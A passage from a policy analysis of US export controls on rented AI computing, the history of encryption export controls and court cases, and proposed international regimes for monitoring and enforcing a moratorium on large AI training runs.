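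The 90 days are also long enough for Tencent's 15,000 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A moratorium with the same grace period would in effect allow every developer with a large cluster one more run.

#### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre may exceed the trigger without a licence if the Chinese customer uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, based on information such as users' behaviour and past purchases. Online shops and video apps use such systems. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement, and BIS has published instructions online.

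This exception is probably valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. It is also easy to abuse, because the same cluster can train a recommender system or a language model, and the data centre's operator cannot easily tell which without reading the customer's code. The detectors described earlier would not distinguish the two, because they separate training from other computing, and recommender systems are also trained. BIS would rely mainly on the customer's word, as India already does when it requires providers to record the purpose of a rental.

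#### Where the rule stops

The rule does not apply to chips in the United States because nobody has exported them. National Law Review therefore concludes that a Chinese company may still rent computing from an American data centre without a licence under this rule. The identity checks for foreign customers that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have given the government some information about such rentals.

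This gap makes some sense because American police and courts have direct power over a data centre in Texas, and the president could use sanctions law against a specific customer. But those powers are useful only if somebody notices the customer, and the new rule requires checks and reports only when chips go abroad.

### Does BIS have the power?

The rule's legal basis is disputed because, as BIS said in 2009, a provider of computing ships nothing to its customer. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, since it regulates a service that companies outside the United States provide to each other. BIS had also asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, so opponents can argue that BIS knew it lacked the power.

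BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. Export rules have long required licences for otherwise harmless goods that the seller knows will go into a missile or a chemical weapon. A licence requirement for chips that will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies works the same way, since the regulated act is still the export of a chip. Wiley thinks the rule considerably narrows the exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning the older opinions.

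Chips already abroad are a harder case. BIS relies on the idea that a new use is a transfer, and the EAR do define some changes of end use as transfers. But a data centre that was already renting its chips to Tencent before the rule has not changed their use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a data centre would be breaking after the 90 days. BIS can probably still punish it by refusing licences for future chips, which may be why BIS threatens to do so in the rule.

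BIS claims that part of the ban is not new. In its view, section 744.23, the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, has always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing. The rule also covers cases where the Chinese company was the real buyer, directly or indirectly. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

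The claim surprised many in the industry. National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition nobody could see had existed for three years, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The criticism seems justified. If renting to a Chinese company had plainly been illegal since 2023, BIS would hardly have needed to describe it in 2025 as a warning sign of some other offence. But the words "for an entity" are broad enough to cover a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant.

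If INF Tech or Tencent used more than half of the computing at its data centre, BIS could now say that the supplier had needed a licence all along. If the company used less, the old rule did not apply even on BIS's reading. Lawyers generally regarded the rentals as lawful at the time, but BIS has not accepted this view.

A moratorium based on BIS's existing powers would raise the same doubts more strongly, because it would apply those powers to customers with no connection to an embargoed country. Legislators could avoid the problem by covering remote access in the law from the start, as the Remote Access Security Act does for foreign customers.

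### Nvidia's limit and the sellers' response

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a requirement that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia gave the instruction orally and applied it to new contracts. Singh instead describes a refusal to sell to providers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The two versions could give different results for a provider that charges Chinese customers more than others.

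Either version resembles the 50 per cent test that BIS applies to older arrangements, and both are much looser than section 744.24 for a large provider. A cloud with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, although that is almost 15 times BIS's trigger. A small cloud that rented 300 of its 400 B200s to Chinese companies would exceed Nvidia's limit but stay below BIS's trigger.

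After the government announced the rule on 16 November, companies that resell Nvidia's chips told specialist AI clouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying, according to a CNBC report that Singh summarises. The warning applied even to providers that rent only a small part of their capacity to Chinese firms. Some sellers were also looking for new buyers for chips they had meant to supply to data centres with Chinese tenants.

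The sellers' overreaction is understandable. They would be blamed for a forbidden use, and they cannot measure how much computing each tenant of a distant data centre receives, so refusing everyone from China is simpler than counting TPP. Their response is encouraging for the enforcement of a moratorium, because within about ten days of the announcement they were already using their control over chip supply to put pressure on foreign providers, although it is unclear how many have complied. But the warning also covers rentals that the rule allows without a licence. This is worrying because, under a moratorium, nervous sellers might similarly press providers to refuse any start-up that wanted to train its own model.

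### The argument over cloud controls

The main argument for controlling rentals is consistency. If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy 1,000 B200s, it should not be able to lease the same computing from a neighbouring country without one. BIS makes this argument when it says the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

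A developer needs a cluster only during a training run, so a three-month lease may be as useful as ownership. If so, restrictions on sales would mostly affect what Chinese companies pay and where the chips they use are located, rather than which models they can train.

Opponents can cite Egan and Heim's point that a provider can cut off a tenant at any time, which makes renting the safer way to supply a rival. Renting also leaves records of who used a chip and for how long. If Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad, they may smuggle more chips or buy from Huawei, which would help Huawei improve.

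The ability to switch off a tenant is useful only if someone uses it in time. Before November, providers in South-East Asia had no legal duty to watch for large training runs and no commercial reason to interrupt one. Once a run has finished, the customer can copy the weights to China, and ending the lease no longer helps. The ability to switch off a tenant is therefore a good argument for supervised renting, under a licence with conditions, but a weak one for the unsupervised renting that took place. Section 744.24 allows for supervision because BIS considers each application separately, though BIS has not said what conditions it would accept.

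The effect on Huawei is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware notes that many Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia's chips for their performance and reliability, and expects them to rush to find replacements if they lose access. How much Chinese chipmakers would benefit depends on how many advanced chips they can produce, which the controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit.

In the same year that BIS restricted renting, it also approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to companies inside China, where the United States has far less control over their use. The decisions are legally consistent because both involve case-by-case licences. But a government worried mainly about dangerous training runs would have more reason to allow chips to be leased in Japan than sold to Shenzhen.

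Politics may partly explain the rule's timing. Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy surrounding Huang. That is one critic's interpretation, and Congress had been discussing the same gap for much longer. Still, export controls on rented computing depend on an administration's priorities, as controls on sales do.

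### China's response

China objected within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law to control what happens in other countries. He accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and third countries.

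The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The ministry also called on both sides to settle their differences through consultation. Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be.

The dispute over chips came as Presidents Xi and Trump were about to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. A truce that had brought down tariffs in 2025 was due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The dispute also threatened to complicate the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety, which officials were preparing.

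The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has some merit. Under the rule, a Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to rent a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer, even though none of the three countries has forbidden the transaction. The US can insist on this because almost every advanced chip depends on American technology and every provider wants more chips. A moratorium that included China would need a different basis, because the Chinese government would have to apply the limit to its own developers, and it is unlikely to do so under a system that treats only Chinese companies as needing monitoring.

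### Headquarters and training runs

Whether section 744.24 applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it can use, while a moratorium would depend on the size of the training run. In the table, both rules are applied to the same rentals, assuming that the ban begins at 10^24 FLOP and covers both countries, each run lasts 90 days, and the data centre has no other customers from D:5 countries.

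| Rental | Licence under section 744.24? | Forbidden by the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 400 B200s in Japan, running a finished chatbot | Yes | No |
| Chinese company, 300 B200s in Japan, training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Chinese company, 15,000 B200s in Texas, training with 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| American company, 15,000 B200s in Japan, training with 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |

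The last case is the most important for a moratorium because American companies are the most likely to attempt such a run. Lowering the trigger would cover the second case but not the other two forbidden runs. It would also cover more Chinese companies that only wanted to run finished models.

BIS's policy of May 2025 came closer to a moratorium's concerns because it singled out the training of AI models. It was difficult to apply, though, because a supplier had to judge whether a model might help with weapons or military intelligence. A seller can check headquarters and chip numbers more easily, and before it ships anything, but these checks don't show BIS what most customers are computing.

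The rule considers the purpose of a customer's computing mainly in its exception for recommender systems, where BIS accepts a report instead of inspecting. Under a moratorium, every customer with a large enough rental would have to make a similar declaration, and the provider would need a way to check it during the run.

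## What export controls on cryptography cover

BIS also uses the EAR to restrict exports of encryption, and did so long before it restricted AI chips. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. BIS controls it because, according to its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), people abroad may use it to keep information secret in ways that harm law enforcement, foreign policy and national security. The controls therefore depend on what a product can hide rather than how much computing it performs. They still matter for rented computing because AI servers contain encryption and the encryption and chip rules overlap. They are also the best-known case of a government trying to restrict the spread of code and mostly giving up.

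### The key-length test

The Wassenaar members put encryption in Category 5 Part 2, "Information Security", of their common list of civilian goods. The matching American codes are ECCN 5A002 for hardware, 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or produce either.

A product falls under 5A002 or 5D002 only if it keeps data confidential with a key longer than a set limit. The limits come from BIS's guidance page *Key Length*, and the last column adds typical lengths today.

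| Type of encryption | Limit (bits) | Typical today (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 56 | 128 or 256 |
| Asymmetric, such as RSA | 512 | 2,048 or more |
| Asymmetric, on elliptic curves | 112 | 256 |

In symmetric encryption, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data. Asymmetric encryption uses a pair of mathematically related keys, which have to be longer than a symmetric key to give the same protection. Each extra bit in a symmetric key doubles the number of possible keys, so at 56 bits there are about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key by trial and error in 56 hours. At 128 bits there are about 5 × 10^21 times as many possible keys as at 56.

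The *Commerce Control List* of 2001 already had the 56-bit and 512-bit limits, and nearly every product with modern encryption now exceeds them. The limits no longer separate strong encryption from ordinary encryption, so BIS relies on exceptions to do that.

The entry also covers a product only if information security is a primary function, or if the product is a communications system, a computer or something else that mainly stores or processes information. Building an ordinary mobile phone into a car does not make the car an encryption product. The entry excludes software that only checks passwords, and BIS's *Decontrol* lists further exclusions, such as some smart cards.

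### Mass-market products and License Exception ENC

The mass-market note removes most everyday encryption products from the strict entries. To qualify, a product must be on general sale to the public, and buyers must be able to install it without much help but not easily change its encryption. Phones, web browsers and messaging apps usually qualify. Qualifying products move to ECCN 5A992 or 5D992, which carry few restrictions beyond those on embargoed countries.

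Exporters of other encryption products can normally use License Exception ENC, which replaces the licence with reports and, for sensitive products, a technical review. The table simplifies BIS's text of the exception.

| Product | What the exporter does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption products | Exports at once and reports the product by 1 February of the next year |
| Encryption chips, code libraries and developers' kits; products with unpublished algorithms | Asks BIS to classify the product and waits 30 days |
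| High-capacity network equipment, unpublished encryption source code, tools for breaking into networks | Asks BIS to classify the product, waits up to 30 days, then reports sales twice a year; needs a licence for many foreign government customers |

If BIS has not objected after 30 days, the exporter may go ahead, though BIS can pause the count to ask for more information. Customers in a group of mostly allied countries can usually receive the product during the review.

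The exception excludes Cuba, Iran and a few other countries, but not China. An American company can therefore send an ordinary encryption program to a private Chinese company without a licence, unless the customer is on the Entity List or some other restriction applies. It does need a licence to send the same customer even one H100 chip.

### One program on its way to Brazil

Suppose a firm in Ohio sells a program that encrypts AI models before companies store them on rented servers, and a logistics company in Brazil wants to buy it. The firm keeps the program's source code secret and charges for the program, so it is subject to the EAR. It uses 256-bit symmetric keys, and its main function is information security, so it belongs under 5D002.

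The firm negotiates each sale and sends an engineer to install the program, which rules out mass-market treatment. It then checks the more sensitive categories in License Exception ENC. The program falls outside them because it uses a standard published algorithm, is delivered as a finished product rather than a code library, and isn't network equipment, so the firm can classify it itself. The firm checks the customer against the government's lists, looks for signs of a forbidden use, and may send the program the same afternoon.

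By 1 February, the firm emails a spreadsheet describing the product to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based. It reports each product only once. In a year without new products, it emails to say that nothing has changed.

If the firm also sold a code library that let Brazilian developers build the encryption into their own programs, it would have to request a classification and wait 30 days. It would need a licence to send its secret source code to the Brazilian defence ministry. The sale to the logistics company requires no decision by an official. An American supplier would need a licence under the November 2026 rule to sell the same company a server full of B200s.

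### From munition to ordinary export

These rules remain from a much stricter system. Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions, on the same list as tanks and missiles. A company selling software to the general public could usually get quick export permission only for 40-bit keys, which were already weak.

Programmers easily got around the export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules also treated printed books more leniently than disks. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Norway rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning its printed source code.

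President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996 through Executive Order 13026. Commerce published its own rules on 30 December, according to *Encryption Items* (1998), a later rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Exporters still needed licences for strong encryption. For two years they could export 56-bit products more easily if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the police to obtain a customer's key.

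The 1998 rule relaxed the policy by letting banks and other financial institutions in certain countries receive most general-purpose encryption, with keys of any length and without key recovery. In 2026, BIS similarly exempted recommender systems, a valuable commercial use, before it had settled how the wider rule would work.

The main relaxation came in January 2000, when the government let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers after one technical review. Programmers could post source code online without waiting for approval if they told the government where it was. EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* records the government's statement that it was simplifying the controls and giving American companies new opportunities abroad. The rule also carried out changes agreed at Wassenaar, including the release of mass-market products with keys of up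 to 64 bits. BIS (2002) extended mass-market treatment to longer keys. Since 2021, programmers have not had to notify BIS when they publish source code that uses standard encryption.

### What the courts decided

Two academics challenged the rules in court while the government was loosening them. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for him twice, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's.

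In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. A licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that speakers needed the government's permission in advance. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and the encryption rules lacked clear standards, firm deadlines and proper review by a judge. The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way of operating a machine.

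In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion no longer binds other courts. The government issued the relaxed rules before the rehearing, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in San Francisco. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but the judge dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

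Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence to post most of the programs online. He lost in the district court in 1998 because the judge considered the code too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export rules, and said a court should also consider what the code can do and why the government wants to restrict it. It sent the case back for the district judge to review the rules, which had since been relaxed.

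*Junger* still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it leaves the government considerable room to regulate code. A year after *Junger*, the Second Circuit in New York accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. It did so because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas in it.

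No appeals court ruling against the encryption controls remains in force, so programmers are free to post encryption code today mainly because of the government's concession in 2000. The court cases probably helped. The Clinton administration announced the relaxation four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit, when it risked a lasting defeat. But software companies had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign rivals, and Congress was considering bills to force the government to relax the controls. A later administration could rewrite the regulations, and the courts would then have to answer the question they avoided the first time.

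### Encrypted files on foreign servers

The first place where cryptography rules meet cloud computing is section 734.18 of the EAR, which BIS amended in 2016 to help companies that keep data on servers in several countries. BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* lists four conditions under which someone can send technology or software abroad, or store it there, without exporting it:

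- It is unclassified.
- It is under end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or is at least as effective.
- The sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stay encrypted from the sender's own secure system to the recipient's, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt them. The sender and the recipient may be the same person. Data in transit through a D:5 country over the internet do not count as stored there.

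Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a company that backs up its emails to a foreign server. If the company meets the conditions, it does not have to search the emails for controlled technology first. An export takes place only when the company gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read them, such as a password or decryption key.

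An AI company could use the same exemption to store unpublished software on a rented server in Ireland. It is less clear whether the company could also run the software there, because Section 734.18 covers "sending, taking, or storing" but does not mention processing, and a chip has to decrypt a program before running it. With confidential computing, described earlier, the provider never receives the key, so the company could argue that nobody abroad has received the software. BIS would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

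The exemption covers software and technology, but not chips or computing time. It determines only whether moving certain files counts as an export, not whether a training run is lawful. A moratorium would apply to the run itself, however the developer had encrypted the files.

### AI servers that also encrypt

The other overlap is in the hardware. A server with eight H100s can encrypt data as well as train models, so it can fall under 5A002, or under 5A992 if it qualifies as a mass-market product. The ".z" paragraphs mentioned earlier also keep it under the chip rules.

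BIS added these paragraphs in the October 2023 chip rule, which took effect on 17 November. Paragraph 5A002.z covers products that meet the encryption test and reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090. The exporter has to satisfy both sets of rules, so it needs a licence to send the eight-chip server to Shanghai, even though the server's encryption alone would not have required one.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers these products. Morrison Foerster lists 5A002.z and 5A992.z among the items covered. The new section 744.24 allows no licence exceptions, so a supplier cannot use License Exception ENC to equip a data centre that rents too much computing to Chinese companies.

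### Training code and training runs

Ordinary AI training code does not fall under the encryption entries, because it does arithmetic and does not encrypt data. Some training software encrypts data as it moves between machines, which could bring the package under 5D002. But a finished product of this kind would normally qualify for License Exception ENC, and the exporter would be reporting only its encryption functions.

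Much training code is outside the EAR because its developers have published it. PyTorch, for example, which many laboratories use for training, is free for anyone to download. Publicly available encryption software is also outside the EAR, as BIS explains, though the developer of a free mass-market program must first complete any classification the rules require. Unpublished training code is subject to the EAR, but it usually falls under EAR99, the category for items that no specific entry covers. A company can send EAR99 software to most countries without a licence, unless it knows of a forbidden user or use.

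The chip rules also cover software and technology associated with advanced chips. These entries mainly concern designing and manufacturing the hardware, so a program is not controlled just because it runs on an H100.

A training run is an activity, so it has no ECCN. An American company that runs its own code on chips in Texas exports nothing. If it sends the code to a server in Norway, it exports the code, probably without needing a licence, but BIS does not count the FLOP that the server then performs. The only recent rule that limits the quantity of rented computing applies to customers from China and other embargoed countries, and it is a control on chips.

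### The short life of ECCN 4E091

BIS came closest to regulating training by size in January 2025, when it created ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had released the weights. Exporting the covered weights to any country would have required a licence. BIS chose the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

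The Bureau of Industry and Security said it controlled weights rather than code because the basic designs of AI models are often public, or a rival can work them out with much less effort than training a new set of weights. The weights contain the result of the computing used in training, and they are easy to move. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights is a file of about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

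Two connected provisions would have made the control more relevant to cloud computing. One would have extended it to certain weights that companies trained outside the United States on American-controlled chips. Under the other, in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud providers would have had to treat it as a warning sign if they were renting out computing to help train such a model for a company based in certain foreign countries, since the customer would probably want to transfer the weights to its home country.

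This still did not limit training. An American laboratory could have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP without seeking permission, provided it kept the weights in the United States. A foreign customer could also have completed the run in an American data centre and needed a licence only to export the weights.

The entry also did not apply to published weights. The companies with the largest models mostly keep their weights secret, though, and would have needed licences to store them abroad. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is therefore too harsh in arguing that this and other exemptions made the control largely symbolic. But the exemption for published weights did have a perverse effect, because a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India yet could put them on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese army, without one.

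BIS removed the unenforced control on 19 November 2026, along with the provision on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight report. Model weights no longer have their own entry, and the size of the training run no longer matters. Sending weights abroad can still be illegal if, for example, the exporter knows that the recipient will use the model to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### How far the encryption precedent carries

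The encryption controls failed to keep code inside the United States. One copy was enough for the whole world, foreign programmers could write their own, and users needed only an ordinary computer. All of this applies to AI training code. A moratorium that tried to suppress the code would be about as effective as the rules against PGP, and in the United States it would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. Released weights are equally hard to recall. No court has decided whether weights, which a computer produces and no human can read as an argument, deserve the same First Amendment protection as source code.

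Chips differ from encryption software because training code is of little use without them. Someone who downloaded PGP in 1991 could use it that evening, but someone who downloads the best training software still needs hundreds or thousands of chips for months. Chips such as the H100 also can't be copied by scanning printed pages, which is how the Norwegian volunteers could rebuild a program.

Rented capacity also differs from code in that a provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, while the government cannot regain control of a program once it has leaked. The constitutional argument against a moratorium is weaker too, since Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code and a moratorium would restrict what people do with a very large machine. A developer could reply that training is a necessary step towards producing speech. A court might take that seriously, but *Junger*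 and *Corley* both suggest that it would then look at what the machine was doing.

The old export controls on powerful computers are a better precedent for critics of a moratorium. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the performance limits several times around 2000 because ordinary machines kept catching up with the restricted ones. Ordinary machines could also catch up with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP within a few generations of chips.

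The politics of the encryption dispute are also discouraging for supporters of a moratorium. The government gave way partly because the controls were costing American companies sales, and it relaxed them first for banks, which had a strong commercial case. Chipmakers and cloud providers are much richer than the software companies of the 1990s, and a moratorium would cost them far more.

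## What enforcing a moratorium over rented computing would take

Export controls apply when a chip, a program or a file of weights crosses a border or is transferred to someone else. A moratorium forbids training inside a data centre, so it needs a rule that applies to the training run itself. Parts of such a rule already exist in different laws. The EU AI Act measures training in total FLOP but puts no duty on cloud providers. Section 744.24 of the EAR requires suppliers to check a data centre's customers, but only for ties to embargoed countries. Sanctions law can require a provider to turn a customer away, but not because of the size of a training run.

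A national law could combine these measures. It would limit the total FLOP of every customer, domestic or foreign, and of companies that train on their own chips. Providers would identify their large customers, add up each one's use and report it to an agency that compared reports from all providers. The agency would need the power to order a training run stopped within hours. The law would also have to take effect without a grace period like the one BIS gave data centres in November.

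Even a well-designed national law would leave customers free to rent computing in a country that had no limit. Every country with large clusters would therefore need the same rule, and each government would want proof that the others were enforcing it.

### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues drafted, sets out such a system article by article. The United States and China would lead it as founding members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the monitoring and adjust the limits. The draft divides training runs into bands.

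| Size of run (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with advance notice, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |

The count includes every operation, so a developer cannot get under a limit by switching to 8-bit numbers. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of those models are free to download, so governments cannot stop people from running them but can try to stop large modifications.

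The rules for the middle band would change renting the most. Suppose a university in Madrid wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP on 64 rented H100s, which would take about 23 days and cost roughly $100,000. The Spanish government would first have to report the run to the technical body, with the university's code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could request copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

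Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, an arrangement the draft compares to ordinary cloud computing. This would put many owners in a position close to that of renters. Remote access, which critics regard as a loophole in a moratorium, would help enforce this one by letting owners keep using chips that had been moved into a few large buildings, which inspectors can watch more easily than thousands of server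 rooms.

An appendix schedules the search for chips by cluster size. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take up to two years, which contradicts the 120-day deadline in the main text. The delay does little harm for the smallest clusters, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even on the draft's optimistic assumptions about speed. But a cluster of just under 100 would need only about four months.

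Inspectors would monitor a declared facility continuously. They could use cameras, meters on the power and network cables, the operator's declarations and repeat runs of declared work. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors could also restrict the links between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

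The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. A government that suspects one can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. To compensate, the draft has both governments run their own checks with satellites, intercepted signals and informants, and forbids either to interfere with the other's. Those checks might expose a violation, but they would not give inspectors access to the site.

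States that refuse to join would lose access to new chips and to the machines that make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though the MIRI draft notes that members could cut off this access too. If any state, member or not, began a forbidden project, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it has to remove or disable all its registered clusters.

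### Two other designs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would put more of the enforcement into the hardware. Chips would be unable to exceed a set amount of computation or would need a licence to keep working. Governments would also register chips, license their production and export, and require sellers to check buyers. The plan relies on the technical, tracking and legal measures together and is liable to fail if one is missing, which makes it risky while the hardware measures remain unproven. The MIRI draft allows for the same hardware but can start with human inspectors.

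In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how one country could check another's compliance with a limit, and leave the choice of limit to the negotiators. They arrange the methods in six layers, some inside the chip, some around it and some based on people. The methods include signed certificates of what a chip has run, taps on network cables, partial repeats of declared work, sensors that measure the physical effects of computing, and whistleblower programmes. A cheat who gets past one layer must still get past the others. For a rented cluster, the layers outside the chip are the most useful in the short run because a provider can install them without waiting for a new generation of hardware.

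*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment with one such outside measurement. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, meaning an idle chip or one running a finished model, and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples of training, including training disguised in five different ways. An inspector would therefore not need to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

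If the operator secretly trains a model during setup, while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and will raise no alarm later. Like the detectors described earlier, it also cannot distinguish a small, lawful training run from a forbidden one.

### How to Catch a GPU

Plans of this kind rarely say how small a forbidden training run can become before enforcement fails. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tried to find that point. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Koopmanschap also worked on the Pause Button. They start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break an agreement has to be under supervision, and divide the job into three problems:

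- Supervised chips must not do forbidden work.
- New chips must go only to supervised sites.
- Inspectors must find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

They then sorted the measures in eight proposals under these problems. The proposals were the three designs above; Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*; two studies of verification, one by Wasil and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues; and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The table shows how many of the categories of measures each proposal contains.

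| Proposal | Ban begins at (FLOP) | Supervised chips (15 categories) | New chips (11) | Hidden chips (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | None given | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | None given | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker, Kulp and colleagues | None given | 7 | 3 | 5 |
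| Scher and Thiergart | None given | 11 | 6 | 7 |

The number of proposals that include a measure shows what the planners have thought about, but not how well the measure works. Two of the eight proposals include no way of finding hidden chips. Only the proposals by Al Ramiah et al. and Miotti et al. would make cloud providers check their customers, and only the MIRI draft includes possible restrictions on cloud access for states outside the agreement. Most of the proposals concentrate on data centres and chips, which is reasonable if inspectors watch every chip in a data centre. But an inspector at one data centre cannot tell whether a tenant is running the rest of a job in another country.

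Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could control supervised chips at any threshold, because the operator or an inspector could cut the power to the building if every other check failed. They reach a similar conclusion about new chips, because few companies make them or their parts. Only three firms, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments could halt production if they could not track the output. Secret factories might become practical at much lower thresholds, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

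The analysis treats the problem that includes rented chips as solvable, since a provider's data centres are known and the provider can switch off any machine in them. This result is helpful for a moratorium, but it rests on generous assumptions. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, as well as how the United States and China would check each other's inspections.

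#### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

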